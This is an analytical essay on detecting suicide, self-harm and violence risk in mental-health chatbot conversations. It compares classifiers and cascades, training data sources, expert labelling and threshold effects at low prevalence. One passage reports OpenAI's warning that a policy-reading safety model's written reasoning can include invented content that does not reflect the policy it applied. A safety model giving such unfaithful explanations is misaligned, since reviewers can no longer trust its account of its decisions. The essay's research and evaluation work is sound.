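At 90% recall, MindGuard 8B raises about 34 false alarms on these 67 conversations and Llama Guard 3 8B about 72. The two models look much closer on AUROC, a more common measure. AUROC is the chance that a random unsafe message scores higher than a random safe one, and it is 0.982 for MindGuard 8B and 0.970 for Llama Guard. Even 34 false alarms is about one for every two conversations, which would be a lot if each led to anything more intrusive than a banner.

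Fine-tuning evidently helped. Qwen3Guard 8B, the model MindGuard 8B started from, had a false-positive rate of 15.0% at 90% recall in its stricter mode. But some of the improvement must come from the definitions, because Qwen3Guard uses its own categories and could not be given Sword Health's definition of unsafe.

MindGuard 8B compares less well at the default settings. On self-harm, it and gpt-oss-safeguard 120B both found 15 of the 20 messages, and they wrongly labelled 13 and 12 safe messages as self-harm, respectively. MindGuard's whole lead in recall at these settings came from harm to others, where it found every case but raised 19 false alarms to the larger model's 5. MindGuard's results are still good for a model a fifteenth of the size. But the combined score is little help to someone who wants a suicide detector, and missing 5 of 20 self-harm messages is a poor result on the harm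 that most of these systems are built to catch.

The high-recall comparison may also put gpt-oss-safeguard at a slight disadvantage. The team ranked messages by the probability each model gave to the word "unsafe". When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning may already have determined the label, so its probabilities could bunch near 0 and 1 and leave little room to adjust the threshold.

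A second set of tests checked whether a classifier makes a chatbot safer. An LLM played patients whose crisis emerged partway through a conversation, and whenever the classifier flagged danger, the AI therapist received an instruction to respond to it. With GLM-4.6 as the therapist, MindGuard 4B cut the share of crises that got no safety response from 25.1% to 7.6%, a 70% reduction. The best general-purpose classifier reduced it by 44%. Farinhas and colleagues present these tests as an illustration. GLM-4.6 wrote and labelled the training messages and also judged the therapist's replies, so the comparison with the psychologists' labels is much better evidence that MindGuard works.

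### What 42 positives can show

With 42 positive messages, each additional miss lowers recall by 2.4 percentage points, and each additional missed self-harm message lowers self-harm recall by five points. Reaching 90% recall means finding 38 of the 42, and reaching 95% means finding 40, so the two operating points in the table differ by two messages.

By the usual formula for a proportion, a classifier that finds 38 of 42 messages could have a true recall of about 78% to 96%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes that the messages are independent, but these came from only 17 conversations. A classifier that recognizes one patient's way of hinting will probably catch several of that patient's messages.

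The false-positive rates look more reliable because the team calculated them from 1,092 safe messages. But the team measured them at a threshold that depends on the few unsafe messages with the lowest scores, and replacing two or three of those messages could change the threshold considerably. MindGuard's advantage over Llama Guard is probably real, since it appears at both recall levels and for both model sizes. The difference between MindGuard's two sizes is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

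### Other sources of training data

**Real chatbot conversations** are the closest match to the text the classifier will screen. They are also private, and risk is so rare in them that a random sample is almost useless for training. At OpenAI's estimate of one message in 2,000, a team would have to read about 800,000 messages to find 400 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The team could instead search with keywords or an older classifier and label only the results, but the new classifier would then miss the same kinds of cases as the search, because labellers would never see them. Asking users for permission, as in the Ash audit, solves part of the privacy problem but leaves out everyone who declines.

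**Reddit** supplies large numbers of frank first-person accounts. Byun and colleagues took posts from forums on suicide, self-harm, rape and domestic violence, as well as broader ones on depression and loneliness, and had mental health professionals label them. The name of a forum was a poor label for its posts, because some described a different crisis from the one the forum was for, and 186 of the 600 test posts described no crisis. Of the 484 crisis labels in the test set, 209 concerned something in the past, so a classifier trained without that distinction would learn to treat old events as emergencies. Reddit users also tell their story in one post, to strangers who know nothing about them, whereas a chatbot user may reveal the same facts over thirty messages.

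**Private messages** are closer to chatbot conversations in length and tone. *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) used Instagram conversations donated by Americans aged 13 to 21. The 1,224 conversations that mentioned self-harm or suicide came from 151 people, so a classifier may learn the habits of a few friendship groups. The donors were also unusual, because they could take part only if they had had at least two conversations that made someone feel unsafe or uncomfortable. They were writing to friends, who share jokes and memories with them that a chatbot does not.

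**Counselling transcripts** contain a lot of real distress, but also clear answers to follow-up questions that a chatbot might never ask. *VERA-MH* (2026) warns that talk therapy is a poor guide to chatbot use because people are usually much more direct with chatbots. Public "counselling" data may also not come from real conversations. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, compared ten datasets, only one of which consisted entirely of real conversations. In another, professionals performed the sessions as demonstrations, and in a third the counsellor's words were real but an LLM had rewritten the client's.

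**Synthetic dialogue** can provide examples of any rare case on demand without exposing anyone's private life. Its faults are harder to see because the text reads smoothly.

### How synthetic patients differ from real ones

Gong and colleagues used an LLM to label the emotion in each message. Real help-seekers were often neutral, grateful or hopeful, while synthetic patients expressed self-doubt, fear and anxiety much more often. The synthetic patients often reached a believable ending, but their moods depended less on what the counsellor had just said than real help-seekers' moods did. Better instructions to the models made the overall course of the conversations more realistic, but the synthetic patients' moods still responded little to the counsellor.

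*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared patients played by LLMs with patients played by people in medical interviews about breathing problems. Most of the models stayed closer to the clinician's wording than the people did. This result and the earlier one can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because a model can echo the wording of a question while the mood it expresses follows the script. The LLM patients also used fewer hesitations and filler words.

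Other comparisons found similar results for emotional range. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) found that synthetic therapy sessions were more emotionally uniform than real ones. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) also found steadier emotions, along with a more varied vocabulary and slightly fewer words like "I" and "me".

None of these comparisons trained a risk classifier, so the harm to detection is a guess, though a plausible one. A classifier trained on articulate simulated patients whose despair builds over eight messages may be slow to flag someone who jokes about football and then types "anyway. last night for me. bye". Scenarios can at least vary how openly simulated users talk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) combined four levels of suicide risk with three levels of disclosure. Areias and colleagues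 built their patients from real Reddit accounts. Neither method guarantees realism, and *VERA-MH* points out that it is unclear what simulated conversations should be compared with.

### Collecting hard negatives

Without hard negatives in its training data, a classifier can do very well just by spotting the topic of death. Qadir and colleagues' best model detected messages about self-harm or suicide with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 89% when it had to decide whether such a message was about the writer, about someone else or just an exaggeration.

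The simplest way to obtain hard negatives is to write them. MindGuard's safe scenarios include metaphors about death, histories of trauma, and depression without intent. Pairs are especially useful, because they force the classifier to look past the shared words:

- "This deadline will be the death of me."
- "The deadline doesn't matter, I'll be dead by then."

Invented examples cover only the confusions that someone thought of. Human review of real traffic supplies more examples, such as the user reports that Facebook's reviewers dismissed. A company without such reports can run an early version of its classifier on ordinary conversations, have people check the flags, and add the false alarms to the next round of training. These tend to include text that nobody would have thought to invent, such as song lyrics, video-game tactics or a nurse's revision notes.

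A wrongly labelled hard negative does more harm than an ordinary labelling error, because it teaches the classifier to ignore the kind of message it finds difficult. The right label also depends on the labelling scheme. MindGuard's training data treats a passive wish to be dead as safe if the patient also has strong protective factors, which make suicide less likely, such as close family ties. CRADLE Bench counts a passive wish to be dead as a crisis. Merging the two datasets as they are would train a classifier to give opposite answers to similar messages, so a team has to relabel borrowed data under its own definitions first.

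### Why the test set should keep natural prevalence

A team can include as many positives in its training data as it likes. More than a third of MindGuard's training messages were unsafe, about ten times the share in its test set. A classifier trained on so many positives may give scores that are too high on ordinary traffic, which is one reason to choose the threshold on data with a realistic share of positives.

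A more serious problem is that a test set with too many positives overstates precision. At 90% recall and a 3.1% false-positive rate, about 53% of MindGuard 8B's flags on its own test set would be correct. In a million messages with OpenAI's prevalence of one in 2,000, the same rates would give 450 correct flags and about 31,000 false alarms, a precision of 1.4%.

That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the safe messages in MindGuard's test all came from therapy-style conversations and are harder to recognise as safe than requests for recipes. Measuring the size of this bias would require a sample of ordinary traffic. The test set's 3.7% is also not a natural rate for therapy chat, because the psychologists were instructed to play high-risk patients.

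At natural prevalence, positives are so rare that a random sample of 1,134 ChatGPT messages would contain, on average, about half a positive. A practical solution is for the team to use two samples. It can measure the false-positive rate on a large random sample of ordinary traffic. In 20,000 messages, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% would raise about 200 false alarms, enough for a good estimate. The team can measure recall on a separate collection of known positives, then combine the two rates with an estimate of prevalence to predict precision. The positives need to come from somewhere other than the classifier's own flags, such as an audit of conversations it didn't flag, or the measured recall will be far too high.

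### When experts disagree

The 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians concerns ChatGPT's replies, not users' risk, so it doesn't set an upper limit on how good labels in this field could be. It also isn't corrected for chance. The equivalent kappa would be roughly 0.4 to 0.5 if half the replies were undesirable, and about 0.1 to 0.3 if only a fifth were.

Chatbot replies seem harder to judge than the risk in a conversation. The psychologists who worked with Areias and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.79 on whether a conversation showed risk and what kind, but only 0.43 on whether the chatbot had responded to the risk appropriately and 0.30 on whether the reply had preserved rapport with the user.

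*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) shows why grading replies is hard. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Reliability for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor, and the psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about those on ADHD. Much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists consistently applying different standards. One wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies two points out of five for respecting boundaries. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help, so the average of their scores reflects a standard that neither of them holds.

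Labels for users' risk can hide the same kind of dispute, for instance over whether a passive wish to be dead counts. A clearer definition can settle that. In the first three rounds of labelling, Byun and colleagues had two annotators label each post and revised the guidelines and categories as they went. But no definition will settle disagreements about what a particular writer meant.

For the second kind, the choice of rule can greatly change the results. MindGuard took the majority label. Areias and colleagues counted a message as risky if even one psychologist did, because a missed case could lead to a death. When they switched to majority labels as a check, their results for self-harm hardly changed, but precision for harm to others fell from 84% to 55%. Many of the flags that had counted as correct were on messages that only one psychologist considered threats. If MindGuard's test had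 used the one-vote rule, it would have had nearly 90 positives instead of 42, by the reconstruction above, and some of its false alarms might have counted as correct flags. Byun and colleagues instead told annotators to apply a crisis label only when the signs were clear, which suits a benchmark better than a detector meant to pick up hints.

A senior reviewer can settle disputed cases, but the way cases are chosen for review affects which mistakes get corrected. In CRADLE Bench, a psychologist re-examined 131 of the 600 test posts because GPT and Claude had disagreed with the human labels. This method finds careless mistakes efficiently but misses any that the humans and the models share. Because the benchmark then scores GPT-5 and Claude against these labels, their results may be slightly too high.

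Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement between annotators instead of averaging it away. A classifier can train on the split in votes, so that a message with two unsafe votes out of three gets a target of 0.67 instead of 1. The resulting score estimates the share of experts who would be worried. This is useful but easily mistaken for a measure of danger. A faint sign that every expert notices would score higher than a grave one that two out of three miss. Storing every annotator's vote takes almost no extra effort and lets a team calculate recall under both the one-vote and the majority rule. If the two figures differ widely, the team should look at the disputed messages before it spends more time on the model.

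## Choosing the kind of model and how much conversation it reads

Once a team has labelled examples, it has to choose what kind of detector to build and how much text to give it. Detectors range from a list of words, which is the cheapest to run, to a large language model that is given a written definition of risk and reasons about each message, which is the most expensive. The amount of text matters because a sentence that is harmless on its own can be alarming when read with the twenty messages before it.

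### Word lists

A word list flags any message that contains one of its entries. An ordinary computer can check thousands of messages a second this way, and anyone can see why a message matched. But the rest of the sentence has no effect on the match, so Crisis Text Line and Facebook moved to trained models.

A longer word list still produces many false alarms. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SuiChat-CN*, collected Chinese chats from public Telegram groups about suicide. With a language model and two psychology experts, they built a list of 3,508 words and phrases, more than a third of them indirect, such as slang, homophones and "leave" for dying. Annotators then labeled the risk in the stretch of chat around each match. They found no risk in about 35% of the stretches, although every one contained a listed word or phrase and came from a group about suicide.

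The list's misses are just as serious. In an analysis with a shorter list of 442 signals, 37.6% of the high-risk stretches contained only indirect signals, so a list of plain words such as "suicide" would have missed them all. The real share is probably higher, because the researchers could only find stretches that contained something on their list. Users also keep inventing slang that the list doesn't include.

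### Scores from embeddings

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A simple formula, such as logistic regression, can turn those numbers into a risk score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Each x is one number from the embedding. Training on labelled messages sets the weights w and the constant b. If the embeddings of farewells tend to have high values in certain positions, training gives those positions positive weights, so "I won't be around by Monday" can score high without containing any word on a keyword list.

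The formula takes almost no compute to run, and the embedding takes little. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests classifiers light enough to run on ordinary processors. However, an embedding compresses a whole message into one set of numbers, which can lose small but important details. "I told my sister I wanted to die" and "My sister told me she wanted to die" share a topic and most of their words, so their scores may be close, though only the first is about the user wanting to die. Negation and tense cause similar problems.

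A probe applies the same sort of formula to the numbers inside the chatbot's own model as it processes a message. The chatbot computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe passed suspicious cases to a language model. Together they achieved most of the language model's performance with little more computation than the probe alone. That work was about people misusing AI, and its findings may not carry over to hints of suicidal intent.

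### Small language models trained for the task

A language model with a few billion parameters processes words in order and in relation to one another, so it can tell the two sisters apart. MindGuard, a model of this kind, raised fewer false alarms at high recall than a model 15 times its size. Such a model needs a graphics processor, but it is fast enough for live use because it only has to produce a short label.

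Training on the task can matter more than model size. Wang and colleagues asked more than 40 language models to sort chats into six risk levels and graded them by F1, which combines recall and precision into a score out of 100. With instructions alone, the best model scored 76.3 and the small Gemma-2-9B scored 48.2. After training on labelled chats, Gemma-2-9B reached 88.2. Some of that gain may come from learning the labellers' habits, and newer large models may do better without training. Training also helps some models much less. Mistral-Small-3.2 gained only 4.5 points.

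The trained model has to infer the definition of risk from the differences between examples labelled safe and unsafe, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It may infer the wrong one. If most of the risky examples are long and sad, for instance, it may flag messages for being long and sad, and the team will discover this only from the model's mistakes. The team also has to relabel examples and retrain the model whenever the category scheme changes.

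### Models that read a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text to judge under it, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a decision. For example, a policy might exclude past suicide attempts unless the user connects them with how they feel today. If someone writes, "I tried to end it ten years ago. This week feels the same," the model can classify the attempt as past, apply the exception because of the second sentence, and flag the message. If the team later wants to treat such cases differently, it can edit the policy without collecting new training data. This makes the approach attractive for new kinds of harm with few examples.

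Its accuracy is harder to judge. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard was right on 46.3% of an internal test and the smaller one on 43.6%. Safety Reasoner, the company's internal tool, scored 52.2%. These figures understate how accurate the models are on a single policy, because each model had to apply several policies to the same text and scored only if it got every one right. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 47%.

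OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The smaller version did especially badly on MindGuard's test, flagging 82% of safe messages at 90% recall. A company with plenty of good labels therefore has reason to train its own classifier, at least for a harm as well defined as suicide.

Reviewers can read the model's reasoning to find gaps in the policy. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content, such as language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was meant to apply. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the policy.

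The main practical problem is time. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion at a time, and fits on one high-end graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, but it still has to write its reasoning before it decides. Farinhas and colleagues consider models like this impractical for live mental-health chats. OpenAI sometimes lets the chatbot answer while its own reasoning model is still working. Whether that is acceptable depends on the response. A helpline banner that appears five seconds late does little harm, but guidance for the chatbot's reply is useless once the reply has gone out. Reasoning also uses a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches.

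### How a cascade saves work

Sword Health's two-stage safety layer is a cascade, in which a first stage with high recall uses little compute and passes suspicious messages to a second stage that uses more. For self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review.

Areias and colleagues measured Sword Health's small classifier with and without its second stage, GPT-5-chat, on two public datasets, NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 (prompts for testing safety filters) and CRADLE Bench (Reddit posts). The table applies the measured rates to a million messages with 500 true cases, based on OpenAI's estimate of one in 2,000.

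| Rates measured on | Detector | True cases found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aegis 2.0 | Classifier alone | 444 | 100,000 | 0.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Both stages | 439 | 16,000 | 2.7% |
| CRADLE Bench | Classifier alone | 445 | 75,000 | 0.6% |
| CRADLE Bench | Both stages | 441 | 59,000 | 0.7% |

At the Aegis rates, the second stage runs on only a tenth of the messages, loses about five true cases and removes 84,000 false alarms. At the CRADLE Bench rates, it also loses about five true cases but removes only 16,000 false alarms. Many of CRADLE Bench's harmless posts come from people who are in distress or describing an old crisis, and a post that misleads the classifier may well be difficult for the larger model too. As with MindGuard's test, the figures probably understate precision on ordinary traffic, so the contrast between the datasets is more informative than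 the figures themselves.

The odds that a flag is correct show where the gain comes from:

odds after both stages = odds before × (recall₁ ÷ false-positive rate₁) × (recall₂ ÷ false-positive rate₂)

The second stage's rates apply only to the messages it receives. On Aegis, it confirmed 98.8% of the true cases and 16% of the false alarms, which multiplied the odds of a true case by 6.2. The resulting odds are 1/1,999 × 8.9 × 6.2, or about one true case for every 36 false alarms. On CRADLE Bench, the second stage confirmed 79% of the false alarms and multiplied the odds by only 1.3.

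*Agentic Security* (2026) uses the same formula for finding flaws in software. In its example, a second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%, but the gain disappears if the second stage repeats the first stage's errors. In that case, two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency". Sword Health's stages use different models, which should help, but the CRADLE Bench result suggests that different models can still make the same mistakes.

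A cascade's running cost depends heavily on its first stage, because that stage processes every exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade for blocking dangerous requests about weapons. Its first model cost about a third as much per exchange as its second but accounted for 77% of the total cost. These figures imply that about 10% of exchanges reached the second stage, and that the cascade cost 43% as much as running the second model on every exchange.

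A smaller first stage would save more computation, but only if it can settle most messages alone. In one configuration, *GLiNER Guard* (2026) used a first model with 147 million parameters, which referred 43% of prompts to a model with 8 billion. A stricter setting raised the F1 score from 77.4 to 81.1 and the share of referred prompts to 62%. The designer also has to decide which messages to refer. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* refers only those with scores close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15 and a margin of 0.05, messages scoring from 0.10 to 0.20 go to the next stage. Widening the margin to 0.15 sends on everything from 0 to 0.30, which would include nearly all harmless messages.

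### Verily's safety filter

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a large language model that the health company Verily set up with detailed instructions. The filter first decides whether a message shows a crisis, then assigns the crisis to one or more of eight categories: suicide, self-harm, violence towards others, psychosis, substance misuse, eating-disorder behaviours, abuse, and neglect. In a cascade, by contrast, the second stage checks for false alarms.

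The main dataset had 1,800 messages written by language models. Half showed a crisis, with 100 messages for each category and another 100 that mixed several. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crises and raised 7 false alarms, for a recall of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. It was less reliable at identifying the kind of crisis, and got at least one category wrong in about 10% of the messages it flagged.

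The researchers then tested the filter on 794 human-written messages about mental health from Aegis 2.0. They also ran two general-purpose guardrails, OpenAI's moderation model and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails model, on both sets.

| Filter | Recall, main dataset | Specificity, main dataset | Recall, Aegis 2.0 | Specificity, Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
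| OpenAI moderation | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

On the new Aegis messages, the filter's false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. The main dataset was much easier. Its harmless messages covered topics such as appointments, insurance bills and diet, so few could easily be mistaken for a crisis. About 91% of its crisis messages stated the risk outright. Two clinicians labelled it almost identically (a kappa of 0.99), which seldom happens with ambiguous text. The Aegis result is therefore probably a better guide to how the filter would handle difficult conversations.

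On Aegis, Verily's filter still found significantly more crises than the other two guardrails, but the three didn't differ significantly in specificity. Nelson and colleagues note that NVIDIA had used messages from this dataset to train its own model, which may have improved its result. On the main dataset, much of the gap between Verily's filter and the others came from categories that the general-purpose models don't fully cover. OpenAI's model flagged only about 10% of the neglect messages and 21% of those on psychosis. But it also missed about a third of the suicide messages, which it was designed to catch.

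When crises are rare, the change in specificity has a large effect on the share of flags that are correct. If 0.5% of messages showed a crisis, the researchers project that 38% of the filter's flags would be correct at the error rates measured on the main dataset, but only 3.4% at those measured on Aegis. They conclude that people need to check its alerts. By contrast, Sword Health's cascade favored specificity over recall on Aegis, with a recall of 87.7% and a specificity of 98.4%. The two teams used different selections of messages, so their results aren't directly comparable.

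Verily paid for the study, and eight of its nine authors were employees and shareholders of the company. Two of those employees labelled the main dataset. One of them and the only outside author, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, changed 7% of the existing labels in Aegis. Both tests used only standalone messages, so the study provides no evidence about risk that builds up over a conversation.

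### From one message to a whole conversation

A detector that reads one message at a time needs little compute and protects privacy well, but it lacks the context to identify what "I've decided to do it" refers to. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of removing context by hiding everything except the suspicious message. For most models that hadn't been trained on the task, F1 fell by only a few points, and a few models improved. F1 fell further for trained models, from 83.2 to 74.4 for Gemma-2-9B and from 84.2 to 74.9 for Qwen3-32B. The annotators had labelled each chat with its context in view, so the test favoured models that were also given that context.

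Most newer designs score each message together with everything before it. MindGuard does this to judge whether the latest message adds a new sign of risk. If a user describes a plan and then writes "ok, goodnight", the last message may count as safe even though the danger remains. The surrounding system therefore has to keep the earlier flag active, as Sword Health's later design does, so that the chatbot's crisis guidance continues for as long as the risk does.

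Rereading the conversation history for each new message takes a lot of computation. Suppose a user sends 30 messages of 50 tokens each, where a token is a word or part of a word. Scoring each message separately means reading 1,500 tokens, but scoring each with all the user's earlier messages means reading 23,250. Storing intermediate results can avoid much of this computation. Long conversations can also exceed the length a model was trained on. MindGuard, for example, was trained on texts of at most 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. Cutting off the oldest part of a long conversation may remove the only clear statement of intent.

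Reading only the beginning of a conversation is worse. When Wang and colleagues showed models the first 30% of each chat, the models could already recognise most of the harmless ones. They performed poorly on suicide attempts, the most serious cases, until they had seen most of the chat. These were group chats, and private conversations may develop differently. Areias and colleagues found no drop in their system's performance as conversations grew longer, but only 47 of their 400 test conversations had 19 turns or more.

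A detector can also read the conversation after it has ended. This gives it the most evidence and suits an audit, but by then it is too late to show a banner or improve a reply.

The chatbot's replies are also evidence, and a detector that scores only the user's messages could miss concerning behavior by the chatbot. In the simulated conversations in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), chatbots behaved in more concerning ways as the exchange went on, especially with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. Some conversations worsened gradually, some became concerning after the first turn and stayed that way, and others recovered.

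### OpenAI's safety summaries

Signs of risk can also be spread across separate conversations. Suppose someone writes on Monday that they see no point in going on and have begun giving their things away. On Thursday they open a new chat and ask for help with short letters to their friends. The request looks like an ordinary writing task to any system that can't see Monday's conversation.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for an unspecified "limited time". Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much history to consider and for how long. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and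 harm to others, though OpenAI may try similar methods for biological and cyber risks.

OpenAI reported these gains in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---:|---:|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The summaries can explain only the second row, because they describe earlier conversations and the first row covers single conversations. The first row reflects other changes to ChatGPT's training and policies.

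OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates or the number of test conversations. If the 50% improvement is relative, it could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and ChatGPT gave the safe response in at most two thirds of the long suicide and self-harm tests before the update. If the improvement is in percentage points, the earlier rate was at most half. OpenAI chose difficult cases for the tests, so neither figure describes everyday use.

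The company also didn't report a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the model writes a summary about someone who was never in danger. The gains are in ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether the classifier that raises flags uses the summaries or benefits from them.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could reflect small errors in many summaries or serious errors in a few. If the scale starts at 1, as many as one summary in six could have received the lowest score while the rest scored 5. A false statement in a summary matters more than one in an ordinary reply, because it may affect how the chatbot treats the person for as long as OpenAI keeps the summary.

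OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse. Replies with and without the summaries were broadly comparable, and users showed no meaningful preference between them. This is useful evidence that someone with a summary can still get normal help with a spreadsheet. A harder test would be an ambiguous but innocent request, such as a question about a parent's medication from someone who was suicidal last month. OpenAI reported no separate result for requests like this.

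### The privacy cost of remembering risk

ChatGPT users can turn off memory and correct or delete what it has stored, but these controls don't cover the use of context for safety. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the use of context in rare, high-risk situations is separate from the personalisation settings, and its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that turning off memory and personalisation doesn't disable this use. Someone who opens a temporary chat for a fresh start may therefore still get replies that draw on an earlier crisis.

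There is a reasonable case for not letting users turn off the summaries. People who have decided to hide a plan might be among the first to do so, and the summaries would then be missing where they matter most. A few sentences about danger are also less intrusive than letting a model search every old conversation.

But the notes contain some of the most sensitive facts a company can hold about someone, and a data breach or lawsuit could expose them. People who learn that the chatbot remembers such things may also stop confiding in it, which would give the detector less evidence. A published time limit on the notes and a way to see and dispute a summary would reduce these risks without letting anyone turn the system off. Memory helps only with people who have a history, so it can't help in a first conversation. Alerts may have the same weakness, since Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for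 Teens Risk Assessment* reported no parental alerts on more than a dozen new accounts.

### When one early flag colours everything after it

A stored warning can also distort later judgements. At the Aegis rates in the cascade example, only 2.7% of flags would be correct, but a system that stored just the label "high-risk user" would treat everyone flagged as dangerous. It could also count the same evidence twice. If the classifier reads an old message in the history and also receives a note that the message was flagged, the note adds no new evidence but may still raise the score.

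Old labels can cause missed cases as well as false alarms. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how stored memories mislead AI systems, calls this problem "Historical Label Fixation", in which a system comes to treat a tentative early impression as a diagnosis. In its example, a user with a record of anxiety now sleeps little without feeling tired, talks very fast and then crashes. These could be signs of mania, but a system that relies on the old label may treat them as more anxiety. Another of its categories covers systems that recall their own earlier reassurance and use it to play down worsening symptoms.

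In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), the LLM judge received a description of the user's situation but not the earlier conversation, so that earlier replies would not influence its verdict on the current one. In their audit of the Ash chatbot, Stamatis and colleagues gave the judge the history and told it that this could help explain what a user meant, for example by "still feeling this way", but that the current session had to justify the flag. Past suicidal thoughts were not enough, and neither was "cumulative risk" without clear signs in the present.

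The Ash rule protects people who have recovered, but it would also miss the cases OpenAI's summaries are meant to catch, where the later conversation looks innocent by itself. A company can resolve this conflict by requiring more evidence from the current conversation for more intrusive responses. Monday's message is enough reason for the chatbot to ask on Thursday how the person is feeling and what the letters are for, but it is a poor reason to contact anyone else unless Thursday's conversation also points to danger.

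The wording of the stored note also matters. A later model can weigh "On Monday the user said they were giving their things away" against what the user says now, but if the note says "high suicide risk", the model receives only a conclusion that may have been wrong from the start. A team can check how much the note affects the score by scoring the same message with and without it. If the score is high only with the note, a reviewer should know that before deciding what to do.

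## Setting the threshold between missed cases and false alarms

Every kind of model needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how rare true cases are and how much harm each miss and each false alarm does.

### How rare cases lower precision

To calculate precision, a team needs only the recall, the false-positive rate and the prevalence. Correct flags make up a share of all messages equal to recall × prevalence. False alarms make up a share equal to the false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Therefore:

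precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Verily's filter achieved a recall of about 99% and a false-positive rate of about 0.8% on its main dataset. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, so a million messages would include about 500 true cases. A detector with Verily's rates would catch 495 of them and miss 5. It would also flag 0.8% of the other 999,500 messages, adding about 8,000 false alarms, so its precision would be about 6%.

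If 1% of the messages were true cases, the same detector would catch 9,900 out of 10,000 and raise about 7,900 false alarms, for a precision of 56%. Precision is higher because there are twenty times as many true cases to find, while the number of false alarms hardly changes, since nearly all messages are harmless either way. To reach a precision of 50% at OpenAI's prevalence, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.05%, a sixteenth of what it was, without losing any recall.

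OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in the same proportion of messages. The table shows how the same detector would perform on a million messages for each harm OpenAI has measured.

| Signs of | Share of messages | True cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
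|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicidal ideation or intent | 0.05% | 495 | about 8,000 | 5.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 297 | about 8,000 | 3.6% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 99 | about 8,000 | 1.2% |

OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when cases are so rare. The same problem affects any estimate of prevalence based on a detector's flags. The detector above flags 0.85% of all messages, 17 times the true share of cases, so a team has to subtract the false alarms it expects. If the false-positive rate is 0.80% but the team believes it is 0.75%, the team will conclude that there are twice as many cases as there are. If it believes the rate is 0.85%, it will conclude that there are none.

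### Messages, conversations and users

The 56% and the 6% are not fully comparable. OpenAI's 0.05% is a share of messages, whereas a prevalence of 1% is more likely to describe the conversations or users of a mental-health service. A detector's error rates depend on whether it classifies messages, conversations or users.

Suppose a harmless conversation has 30 messages, each with a 0.8% chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.992³⁰, or 21%. The real figure is probably lower because errors cluster. A user who writes horror stories may set off twenty false alarms while most users never set off one. Recall also tends to rise with conversation length, since the detector has several chances to flag a conversation in which someone in danger writes several risky messages.

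For the same reason, a message-level error rate does not apply to OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of risk. The estimates for users and messages also define risk differently, because only the message estimate includes implicit signs. A company should measure errors in the unit its response affects. That unit is the message if a flag changes the chatbot's next reply, and the user if a flag leads to a call to a relative.

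### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A precision of 6% means about 16 false alarms for every true case. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

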